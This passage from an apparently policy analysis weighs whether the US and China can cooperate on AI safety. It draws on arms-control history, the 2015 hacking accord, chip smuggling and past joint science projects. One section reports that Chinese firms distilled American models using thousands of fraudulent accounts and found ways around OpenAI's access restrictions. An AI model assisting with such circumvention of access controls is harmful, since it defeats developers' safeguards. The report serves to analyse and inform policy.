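De la Bruyère and Picarsic's essay portrays China almost uniformly negatively. They describe the Chinese Communist Party as the "recurring bad guy" in the COVID-19 pandemic, the theft of American reactor designs and a series of false climate promises. They expect Beijing to turn any partnership against the rest of the world, and they call even conciliatory Chinese commentary propaganda. Some of their evidence is weak. For example, they write that the virus "likely emerged" from a Chinese laboratory that received American money, but its origin is still disputed. Despite this negative view of China, they say that cooperation should be "earned, not assumed", which implies that China could earn it, though they don't explain how.

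McGuire's argument doesn't depend on this view. He writes that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of dangerous models, and that dealing with the risk will eventually require cooperation. He thinks China is unwilling to bargain because it is behind, believes it can catch up, and fears no penalty for cheating. Many governments would act the same way, and McGuire expects Beijing to behave differently once its position changes. However, he also doubts that China would keep any agreement it signed today, so a good Chinese offer would probably not change his mind until the American lead had grown.

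The R Street Institute's argument does not depend on any particular view of China. Its examples of countries that abandoned or cheated on treaties are Japan, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq. The institute advises against accepting limits when you cannot check whether the other side is keeping to them, which would apply equally to an agreement with a friendlier competitor.

### Talks as a bargaining chip

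China openly makes cooperation on one subject depend on concessions in another, a practice called issue linkage. In September 2021 John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, wanted to keep climate change apart from disputes over trade and human rights, as Reuters reported in *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, refused, telling Kerry that Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert, according to China Daily (2021).

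Eleven months later Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. Beijing responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation on subjects including climate change, criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). One set of talks was about avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. A channel for AI incidents would have much the same purpose, and Beijing might close it during a crisis, when both countries would need it most.

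But breaking off talks is a way of punishing Washington, and doesn't show that Beijing uses talks to obtain technology. McGuire bases that claim mainly on the official AI talks of 2024, where he says Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. They may well have hoped to get the controls lifted, but the Biden administration tightened them again that December. American negotiators can listen to such demands and refuse them.

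American governments also link cooperation on one issue to disputes over another. Washington suspended military contacts after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Beijing did so ten years later after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade. Nancy Gallagher (2019) describes both episodes in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* and adds that the first Trump administration made the future of US-Russian nuclear limits depend on whether China would join them.

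The 2022 suspensions did not last. Climate talks resumed that November, after Biden and Xi met in Bali, and a year later the two leaders agreed to restore the military talks. But linking the talks to other disputes had left the two armed forces without regular contact for more than a year, a long time to have no way of discussing near-collisions.

Wang's remarks also give some support to people who blame hostile framing. CGTN (2021) reported that at the same meeting he urged Americans to stop viewing China "as a threat and rival". But he also asked them to stop containing China, and Beijing broke off the talks a year later over a visit to Taiwan, so describing China less harshly would probably not have saved the talks.

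### Promises kept and broken

McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments. Gallagher's history is more favourable. China refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but joined in 1992. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on the first possible day and made major concessions during the negotiations for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. It promised in 1994 not to export ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, and in 2000 not to help other countries develop such missiles. Gallagher acknowledges that major questions remained about whether China kept those two promises.

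According to The Washington Times (2026), a May 2026 Congressional Research Service report found that the Chinese government had stopped taking a direct part in nuclear proliferation and in transfers of complete missile systems, but that Chinese companies were still selling nuclear and missile-related goods to Russia, North Korea and Iran. Weak export controls could explain the sales, but Beijing may also simply tolerate them, since a government that can make AI companies pass a political review before launch could probably do more to stop missile parts from leaving the country. De la Bruyère and Picarsic similarly complain that Beijing voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea, but that the G7 countries and others asked it in 2022, without success, to stop helping banned petroleum products reach the country.

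Other charges are harder to judge. In the review of the Biological Weapons Convention in its 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department expressed concern that the Chinese army was continuing biological research with possible military uses and was using AI to help (The Washington Times, 2025). Much of this research is dual-use, meaning it could serve either protective or harmful purposes, so the concern falls well short of proof that China has biological weapons.

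In February 2026 an American official accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and trying to conceal it. China called the charge groundless and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the international monitoring network had recorded two tiny seismic events twelve seconds apart that day. But the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. A Norwegian seismology foundation could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The test ban treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions, but only once it enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

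This kind of uncertainty is the R Street Institute's main reason for opposing any agreement. The institute cites two past treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the other signatories planned their fleets around it, which left them at a disadvantage when Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks AI would be harder to police than battleships, because inspectors could measure a ship's tonnage but could not tell whether an AI research programme was complying with a treaty.

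The treaties probably did less harm than this suggests to the countries that complied. The naval treaty limited Japan to three tons of battleship for every five American tons, so it restrained Japan too for as long as it lasted. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention, so the United States gave up little that it wanted to keep.

Computing power might also serve as AI's equivalent of tonnage. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that the two countries could verify commitments by tracking its use. Tracking might reveal a very large training run, but it would not show whether a company had tested the resulting model honestly.

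### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

In September 2015, after the Obama administration threatened sanctions, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or "knowingly support" hacking to steal companies' secrets for commercial advantage. They also set up a hotline and two working groups, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. For a while, China seemed to keep the agreement, which did not forbid ordinary spying on governments and armies.

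Most of the fall in Chinese hacking of American targets came before Obama and Xi reached their accord. The security company FireEye examined 182 break-ins at American targets by 72 Chinese groups. It counted more than 60 operations in 2013 and just over 30 by early 2015. After the accord, active economic espionage operations fell from around two dozen to a handful, according to The Cipher Brief.

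The threat of sanctions could explain some of that early fall, but there are other explanations. MIT Technology Review reported that some former officials and security experts wondered whether purely commercial hacking had ever been a priority for China's central government. If it hadn't, Xi had given up little. The hackers may also have become harder to detect or chosen other victims. A year after the accord, the Council on Foreign Relations noted that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. In June 2016 an American official said the government was not yet ready to declare China fully compliant, according to Fortune (2016).

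The improvement did not last. In November 2018, during Trump's first trade war with China, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the accord. Because China's conduct improved for some years before the relapse, the accord can be cited both for and against agreements with China. But its promise was narrow, and outsiders could watch for breaches. Lawfare credits private security companies with supplying the evidence that China was complying, and such evidence can encourage a government to go on complying. An AI agreement that only the two governments could check would lack this outside evidence.

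### Smuggled chips and copied models

On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese national whom it accuses of coordinating illegal shipments of Nvidia servers to China. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that Shao used his companies to hide that the orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Some of the Chinese customers had ties to the army. The smugglers allegedly displayed replica servers to get through American inspections after the real ones had gone to China. The department also said that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar.

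In another case, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia components, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had more openly leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

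Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused, so they have reasons to publicise the problem.

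The US government made the same charge in September 2026. The National Security Agency and two other agencies named six Chinese companies, listed the American models each had targeted, and described how the companies disguised their requests. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training costs, because it left out the cost of data from distillation. They said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct.

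China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had admitted to distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry said Chinese AI was the result of self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the ministry did not address any of the allegations about particular companies.

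That omission weakens the denial, and an innocent company would not need thousands of fraudulent accounts. But distillation differs from stealing a model's code or parameters. American prosecutors alleged something closer to that kind of theft in 2024, when they charged a former Google engineer with passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions that case alongside a White House complaint about distillation.

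Smuggling and distillation are good reasons to guard chips and models more carefully. They are much weaker reasons to refuse a warning about a false alarm, because such a warning would give away neither. They also show that a company can harm American interests without being hostile to the United States, since it may only want cheap training data or a profit on servers. The accusations did not stop the two governments from talking. China's commerce ministry called them groundless and threatened countermeasures, but the same statement said that China was willing to discuss AI, and later that month the two governments agreed to open their dialogue.

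### McGuire's "maximum pressure"

McGuire's case for a larger lead starts from the gap between the two countries' models, which he puts at eight months. As long as Chinese leaders think they can close it and have no fear of punishment for cheating, he argues, they will not accept a serious agreement on safety. He sees three ways to change that:

1. The United States could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaved well afterwards.
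2. It could tighten the controls until China saw that it was falling further behind.
3. It could wait for the AI equivalent of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. That crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into agreeing to a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban nine months later.

McGuire wants Washington to stop China from buying American AI chips, renting them through overseas data centres, smuggling them, or making its own with American technology. He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American companies, so it still depends heavily on theirs. He thinks cutting off these routes could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, which he calls "an eternity in AI development".

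His figures help explain that phrase. He writes that the hacking ability of AI models is doubling every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes the best American model four times as capable at hacking as the best Chinese one. An 18-month lead would make it about 23 times as capable, and a 24-month lead 64 times. It isn't clear what "64 times as capable" would mean in a real attack, but Chinese officials would have good reason to worry about a lead that large.

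McGuire expects that worry to bring China's leaders into negotiations. He argues that even modest limits on American AI would make China safer, so they would want an agreement but have little leverage over its terms. He thinks they would also keep it, because they would fear that superior American models could help Washington catch and punish violations. That last claim needs more explanation. He writes that nobody could verify an agreement today, but he doesn't describe how a better model would find a hidden data centre or prove that a company had skipped a safety test.

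A longer lead could help with safety even if China never conceded anything. Suppose an open Chinese model matches the hacking ability of the best American model after eight months. Defenders with early access to the American model have those eight months to fix the flaws it finds before anyone can download an equally good tool. A two-year lead would give them two years. But chip controls would not stop Chinese companies from distilling each new American model, so the lead might grow less than McGuire expects.

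### Whether China would concede or race harder

China has given in to American pressure before. As its economy opened up, it became more vulnerable to sanctions, and Gallagher finds that it gradually began to avoid controversial nuclear exports when the likely sanctions would cost more than the sale was worth. The 2015 accord also followed a threat of sanctions. In both cases Washington objected to something specific, and China could remove the threat by stopping it, without giving up much.

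Pressure has worked less well when China's own military strength was at stake. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, wanted China to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, and said Americans knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". The Diplomat's *Can China Be Compelled Into Arms Control?* (2020) found little reason to expect such threats to work, and China stayed out. China had somewhat more than 200 nuclear warheads at the time and, by the Pentagon's estimate, more than 600 by 2024. It might have built them anyway, but the threat of an arms race did not stop the buildup.

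Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, found that many Chinese strategists saw American calls for arms control as a trap to lock in American superiority. Hiim and Trøan warned that pressure to join talks could backfire, because Chinese leaders would find it politically difficult to give in. McGuire cites the same school of Chinese thought, which calls arms control a "struggle", as evidence that Beijing will not bargain in good faith. It is also evidence against his plan, because offering talks while campaigning to keep China behind would confirm these strategists' suspicions.

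Gallagher's account of why China has accepted limits supports the same conclusion. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after Washington and Moscow had agreed to large cuts in their own arsenals, which Chinese leaders took as a sign that the superpowers were moving towards China's view of nuclear weapons. The promise of American nuclear technology had not been enough to bring it in. The Soviet record is mixed. Moscow signed the 1963 agreements while it was far behind in nuclear weapons, as McGuire's theory would predict. But it then spent years building missiles and accepted limits on them only in 1972, when it had roughly caught up.

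Brundage and Werner argue that China might race harder if its leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Party's survival. It might cut corners on safety, merge its AI efforts into one national champion, attack chip supply chains or bring forward an invasion of Taiwan. In 2025 the two did not think Beijing saw AI that way yet. They also argue that export controls only delay China's development of very powerful AI, and cite DeepSeek's success with few chips. That example looks weaker now that American agencies attribute part of the success to distillation.

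McGuire has a good answer to the fear of a faster race, which is that China could not race much faster without chips. Brundage and Werner think China could build the power supply for a giant data centre sooner than the United States, but electricity is of little use without processors. This answer doesn't cover theft or an attack on Taiwan, though, and both might become more tempting as the legal routes closed.

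The assurance game described earlier shows how pressure could make Chinese restraint either more or less likely. With the original payoffs, China should restrain itself if it thinks the chance of American restraint is above about 67%. Suppose that tighter controls make racing against the United States pointless, so that China's payoff when both countries race falls from 2 to 0. If nothing else changed, restraint would be China's better choice at any chance above zero, as McGuire hopes. But a larger American lead also makes it more dangerous for China to hold back while the United States races. If China's payoff in that case falls from 0 to −1, the threshold is 50%, still lower than before the pressure. If it falls to −4, the threshold rises to 80%, and the pressure has made Chinese restraint less likely.

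Recent events don't show which effect is larger. China agreed to the AI dialogue in September 2026 despite the chip controls and the accusations of theft, so it will talk under moderate pressure. But McGuire himself writes that Beijing had long wanted such a dialogue, so the pressure may have had little to do with it. China also cancelled maritime safety meetings over one visit to Taiwan, and it could walk out of AI talks if Washington blocked all chip sales to it.

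McGuire's plan therefore depends heavily on whether Chinese leaders believe the United States would accept limits on its own AI. They would have little reason to make concessions to a country they expected to keep racing anyway, and American talk of "global dominance" encourages that expectation. A president with a two-year lead might also see no need to limit American companies, and the R Street Institute would advise against signing an agreement.

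## US-China scientific and technical projects that produced results

China and the United States began working together on science almost half a century ago, without waiting for trust or a decisive American lead. Several of their joint projects continued through crises in which the governments cut other ties.

### The 1979 agreement and its renewal

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The United States wanted ties with China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The agreement sets the terms on which government agencies can exchange scientists and data, but doesn't oblige anyone to do research. Agencies have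 added about 30 protocols and 40 smaller agreements on subjects from farming to nuclear safety. Results are public unless both sides agree otherwise.

Supporters say the agreement gives American scientists legal protection in China and access to large groups of patients. Critics say China used it to catch up. In 2017, American patent officials found that China had commercialised over 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement, without any commercial benefit to the United States.

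The agreement came up for renewal in August 2023. The governments extended it twice, by six months each time, before it lapsed in August 2024. That December they signed a new version that runs for five years from the date of the lapse, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

The new version of the agreement covers only basic research and excludes work on "critical and emerging technologies", as McKenzie (2024) reported in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*. The US government's list of such technologies includes AI. An American official gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the agreement still covers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The South China Morning Post reported that the new version adds provisions on researchers' safety, dispute resolution and equal access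 to data, and that American agencies will review projects more closely.

The two governments signed the renewal in the same month that the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, so they could still reach an agreement while fighting over technology. But the agreement came late and covered less than before, as we would expect if the weaker claim about hostile framing were true. We would expect the same from American complaints about patents and withheld data, so the renewal doesn't show which explanation is right. Under the renewed agreement, joint work on AI safety would probably need some other legal basis.

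### Folic acid and birth defects

Neural tube defects are malformations of the brain or spine, such as spina bifida. They form in the first month of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. In 1983 Yan Renying, an obstetrician at Beijing Medical University, was investigating infant deaths in Shunyi, a county outside Beijing. She found that 7.3 of every 1,000 babies there had such a defect, as Kowal (2007) recounts in *Peking University and the Centers for Disease Control*.

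Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspected that a vitamin deficiency caused the defects, but they had no practical way to test this in the United States. The defects were so rare there that a trial would have taken a decade or more, and women in the comparison group could have bought vitamins themselves.

An earlier trial had shown that folic acid, a B vitamin, protected women who had already had an affected pregnancy. Of those who took it, 0.6% had another, compared with 3.6% of those who didn't, according to *Trends of neural tube defects in urban China*. The trial did not settle whether a small daily dose would protect women with no such history.

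The Americans contributed money and epidemiologists, some of whom lived in Beijing for years. The CDC offered up to $2 million for the 1994 financial year, according to The Tan Sheet's *CDC folio acid grant*. The Chinese contributed the university's staff and more than 16,000 health workers. From 1993 to 1995, the health workers asked women to take a daily pill from their premarital examination until the end of the third month of pregnancy.

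Berry and colleagues (1999), in *Prevention of neural-tube defects with folic acid in China*, compared 130,142 women who took folic acid with 117,689 who did not. These were the main results:

| Region | Defects per 1,000 pregnancies, no folic acid | Defects per 1,000, folic acid around conception | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4.8 | 1.0 | 85% among women who took over 80% of their pills |
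| South | 1.0 | 0.6 | 41% (could be anywhere from 3% to 64%) |

The women chose whether to take the pills, so those who did may have been healthier to begin with. That could explain some of the small difference in the south, but it seems unlikely to explain the difference in the north.

In October 1995, before the results were published, China's health ministry recommended folic acid to all women about to marry, according to Robert Berry of the CDC (*First Lady Hillary Rodham Clinton*, 1998). In 2009 it began giving the pills free to rural women. In five counties of Shanxi, in northern China, the rate of neural tube defects fell from 118.9 per 10,000 births in 2000 to 31.5 in 2014, according to *Sex differences in the prevalence of neural tube defects*, though rural China also became much richer in those years. Americans also benefited from the research. Southern China's rate of neural tube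 defects was similar to that of the United States, so the CDC (2005) took the southern result as a sign that the same dose would help American women.

US-China relations were bad for some of this time. The project nearly ended after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and the two institutions signed their main agreement only in 1991. After the Belgrade embassy bombing in May 1999, the Chinese team feared for the safety of its American colleagues in Beijing, but the results still came out that November. Kowal credits the friendships between the researchers, but it must also have helped that folic acid has no military use. The project's most important safeguard protected the data. Local officials travelled to village clinics to recover missing records, and the team lost track of only 5% of the women.

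### Influenza surveillance and H7N9

The CDC signed its first influenza agreements with China in 1989. A new flu virus from a Chinese poultry market can reach an American airport within days, so the United States had a selfish reason to improve Chinese laboratories. The SARS epidemic of 2003 made those improvements more urgent, and the two countries expanded the work in 2004.

*A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes how China's flu surveillance network grew from 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals in 2000 to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals by 2014. The Chinese government paid for most of the expansion, including $46 million in 2009 alone. The US CDC contributed some money and trained Chinese specialists, 15 of them in Atlanta for up to a year and a half and more than 2,500 others in China. Staff of the US and Chinese CDCs wrote the paper, so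 it is not an independent assessment.

On 31 March 2013 China reported three human cases of a new bird flu, H7N9, and posted the virus's full genetic sequences the same day, according to the China-World Health Organization (WHO) Joint Mission. On 8 April it sent live virus to five laboratories that work with WHO (China CDC, *China shared Human Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Strains with WHO*, 2013). The first sample reached Atlanta three days later. By then American scientists had already designed a diagnostic test from the posted sequences, and they used the sample to confirm that the test worked (CDC, 2013). By 8 May they had sent vaccine manufacturers a strain to grow, according to WUSF (2013), a Florida radio station.

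China also asked for American help with its investigation. Xu, Havers and colleagues tested 20,739 specimens from patients with flu symptoms in the affected areas and found H7N9 in six (*Monitoring Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus through National Influenza-like Illness Surveillance, China*, 2013). The virus had killed 23 of the first 109 people known to have caught it, so it was valuable to both governments to learn that it was not spreading widely unnoticed.

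A live virus is dual-use, since someone could try to make it more contagious. The CDC sent samples only to laboratories with permits, and its own staff worked in high-containment rooms. The genetic sequences went through GISAID, a database for flu researchers. Shu and McCauley (2017) explain in *GISAID* that the database was set up as an alternative to ordinary public databases, with incentives for scientists to share sequences before publishing them.

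The sharing later broke down. *China Has Been Withholding Bird Flu Samples for a Year* (Fleishman, 2018) reports that by August 2018 China had withheld H7N9 samples from American researchers for over a year. The main tariffs of Trump's first trade war began only in July 2018, so they can't explain why China stopped. Years of training and friendship between specialists did not guarantee that the samples would keep coming.

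### The Daya Bay neutrino experiment

Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through almost everything. They come in three types and change from one to another as they travel. By the early 2000s physicists had measured most of the quantities that govern these changes, but not theta-13, which many suspected was zero.

Nuclear reactors emit vast numbers of antineutrinos, the antimatter counterparts of neutrinos. The Daya Bay team placed detectors near six reactors in southern China to measure how many came out, and more detectors about 1.6 kilometres away to measure how many were left. *Observation of electron-antineutrino disappearance at Daya Bay* (An, Bai et al., 2012) reported that the far detectors had recorded only 94% of the expected number. The other 6% had changed type on the way, which showed that theta-13, a parameter governing this change, was not zero. The probability of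 a chance result this large was below one in a million. The team needed only 55 days of data from six of its eight planned detectors, and beat two competing experiments to the result.

China paid for the Daya Bay experiment's tunnels and about half of its apparatus, and the United States contributed $35 million for most of the rest. Cofield reports in *Cultures Collaborate at Daya Bay* that building the whole experiment in the United States would have cost around $100 million. The Americans also needed Chinese colleagues to gain access to the power plant. When Kam-Biu Luk, the Berkeley physicist who chose the site, first wrote to the plant, nobody answered.

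The two sides fixed their costs and tasks in written memoranda, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Safety rules were harder because each country had its own and neither team fully understood the other's. The physicists kept the reactors' power records and the exact distances to the detectors hidden from themselves until they had settled their methods of analysis, so that nobody could adjust the methods to get a preferred answer.

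The experiment continued despite political tension between the two countries. Congress barred NASA from working directly with China in 2011, the year the detectors began taking data. In 2019 the US government put the power plant's owner on an export blacklist for trying to obtain American nuclear technology for military use. The detectors ran until December 2020, when the measurement was six times as precise as it had been at first, according to Berkeley Lab's *Scientists Say Farewell to Daya Bay Site, Proceed with Final Data Analysis* (2020).

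The Daya Bay experiment measured theta-13 and also expanded China's neutrino research. The number of neutrino researchers in China grew from a handful to about 100, and they reused some of the equipment in their next big experiment (Xin, 2021, *How the Daya Bay experiment helped China build a neutrino legacy*). Someone worried about China catching up could count this as a drawback, though theta-13 has no known military use.

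### Aviation safety

In 1992, five airliners crashed in China within four months. China Daily's *The sky's the limit* (2012) quotes the American journalist James Fallows as saying Boeing feared that passengers would stop flying in China and that it would sell fewer planes there. From 1988 to 1997 Chinese airlines lost 2.7 Western-built aircraft per million departures, compared with 1.4 worldwide and 0.5 in the United States and Canada, according to TR News, a transport research magazine.

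From the mid-1990s, Boeing, Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) trained Chinese pilots and air traffic controllers for free and helped officials rewrite the country's aviation rules. The FAA had its own reason to help, according to the Marron Institute at New York University, because Chinese airlines were flying to American airports. China's regulator was willing to enforce the new rules. The US and China also signed an agreement on accepting each other's safety approvals, which aimed for an "equivalent level of safety" (FAA). This protected both sides, because an aircraft or repair shop had to meet a standard before the other country would recognise it.

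By 2007 Chinese airlines had a lower rate of fatal accidents than American or European ones, Pasztor (2007) reported in the Wall Street Journal. Rates based on so few crashes can change quickly, but the improvement lasted. The crash of a Chinese Boeing 737 in 2022 was the first major accident for a Chinese airline in almost a decade, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute.

American help was only one reason flying in China became safer, since Chinese regulators were strict and the airlines were buying newer planes. The two aviation authorities endorsed a joint programme with American companies in 2004, and the help paid for itself, with a US trade agency attributing $720 million in exports to the programme's first four phases (AmCham China). Relations between the governments were mostly good in those years, so the case is weak evidence about cooperation under hostility.

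### Reactors in Ghana and Nigeria

The conversion of two African reactors is a better test of that. China had built small research reactors in several countries, including Ghana and Nigeria, and fuelled each with about a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to around 90%. One core held far too little uranium for a bomb, but a thief who collected several cores would have been a danger to everyone.

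American engineers at Argonne National Laboratory and Chinese engineers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy worked out how to run the reactors on uranium enriched to about 13%, which cannot be used in a bomb. Because this uranium contains less of the isotope that splits easily, the new core needed denser fuel. China had designed the reactors, so it knew them best and could make the fuel and take back the old cores. The United States contributed money and long experience converting other reactors.

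The United States and China tested low-enriched uranium fuel in a reactor near Beijing in 2016, then converted reactors in Ghana in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018 to use it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, helped organise the work, and the old fuel returned to China under guard.

Nigeria's old nuclear fuel reached China in December 2018, during the trade war and in the same month that Canada arrested the finance chief of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, at Washington's request. So serious hostility between two governments does not stop all their cooperation on dangerous technology. But the engineers had begun planning years earlier, when relations were better. Finishing a project while relations are bad is easier than starting one, and most joint work on AI safety has yet to start.

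### Joint research on AI

Much of the cooperation on AI happens without the two governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in the United States and China work together on AI more than those of any other two countries. This includes work on safety. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has kept that position, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

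Two studies from 2026 cover AI as a whole. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* found that US-Chinese co-authorship made up the largest share of international collaboration, at about 12.4%. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* analysed 496,577 papers published between 1990 and 2021. It found that a growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had fallen slightly since 2017.

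Growth in Chinese research can produce both of those trends. Suppose the US and China each publish 1,000 papers a year, including 100 that they wrote together, or 10% of each country's total. If joint papers rise to 150 and China's total triples to 3,000 while the US total stays the same, the joint share rises to 15% of US papers and falls to 5% of Chinese papers, even though the two countries are working together more than before.

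The data on this decline end in 2021, and the last full year in Bucknall and colleagues' count of safety papers is 2022, so neither source shows what happened to joint research after the United States imposed its main chip controls in October 2022. A count of papers is also weak evidence of trust between countries, since a joint paper may just be the work of a Chinese student in California and a former teacher in Beijing.

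### Microsoft Research Asia

The most productive US-China collaboration in AI was a research laboratory that Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998. Microsoft funded it and connected it to American research, and most of its scientists came from China. The lab's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, led by Kaiming He, introduced residual networks. Neural networks process an image in layers, and very deep networks had been making more mistakes than shallower ones, even on the images they had trained on. The team added the input of each small block of layers back to its output, so a block that computes F(x) from an input x passes on F(x) + x. The block then has to learn only a correction to x, and if no correction is useful, it can learn to output zero and leave x unchanged. This let the team train a network with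 152 layers, which won that year's main image recognition contest. Today's large language models use the same technique.

Microsoft Research Asia published the method in "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", so both countries could use it at once. They benefited less evenly from the researchers' skills. Kaiming He moved to Facebook in the United States, while two of his three co-authors went to Chinese companies. Jian Sun became chief scientist of Megvii, a facial recognition company that the US government blacklisted in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Shaoqing Ren became a founder of Momenta, a self-driving car company. Many other founders and engineers of China's AI industry also trained at the laboratory.

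Whether the laboratory was a success for the United States therefore depends on what one compares it with. Microsoft got first-rate research, and American developers got a method they still rely on. But the laboratory also helped build the industry that American chip controls are now meant to slow. Microsoft had few safeguards against this, because in 1998 hardly anyone thought of AI as a strategic technology, and no company can stop its employees from leaving with what they have learned.

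### What AI safety has in common with these projects

Apart from Microsoft's laboratory, these projects had little military value. AI safety work varies more. A method for stopping a customer service agent from deleting files poses little danger, but testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is more dangerous because the testers need to know what would help.

The projects also dealt with a physical problem that was the same for both countries. An H7N9 virus behaves the same way in Atlanta as in Beijing, so American scientists could check what Chinese scientists told them about it. Outsiders can't examine a closed AI model without the developer's permission, but open-weight models allow similar checks. Chinese and American laboratories could each download the same model, run the same test and compare results without revealing secrets. They would learn less this way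 about the strongest closed models, which may be the most dangerous.

American and Chinese AI specialists already have direct ties, as the co-authorship figures show, and many leading Chinese engineers have worked for American companies. But these ties are mostly between academics, while companies build the most powerful models and keep their methods secret from each other as well as from foreigners. The folic acid researchers had no competitors to guard against, and Boeing wanted its Chinese customers to fly safely because it sold them planes. American AI companies sell little in China and compete with Chinese companies elsewhere, so they have less to gain from making Chinese models safer.

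In most of these projects, each side also had something the other needed, such as patients, a reactor site or money. The exchange is less obvious for AI. If the United States is ahead, it may doubt that Chinese researchers have much to offer, but China's many open models and their users would be a good source of evidence about how AI systems fail in practice.

### The missing failures

These projects are well known because they worked, and people who took part in them wrote many of the accounts. A study that ended because a visa application failed gets less attention. The governments also chose what to attempt, and they were more likely to approve research on vitamins than on missile guidance. Even a complete list of approved projects would therefore make cooperation look easier than it would be on a sensitive subject like AI. Security concerns have ended other joint projects.

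A fairer test would trace what became of each of the about 70 protocols and smaller agreements under the 1979 agreement, to see how often projects failed and whether they failed more often when relations were bad. Official records that might help have become scarcer. Congress used to require a report every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy and armed forces, but repealed that requirement in 2016, just before relations got much worse.

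## US-China cooperation that leaked technology or was cut off

On 15 February 1996 a new Chinese rocket, the Long March 3B, took off from Sichuan carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite that the American company Loral had built. The rocket tipped over before it cleared the launch tower and hit a hillside after 22 seconds, destroying a village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other accounts put the number near 100. American engineers then helped find the cause, and their help may have made Chinese nuclear missiles more reliable.

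### Intelsat 708 and the Cox Report

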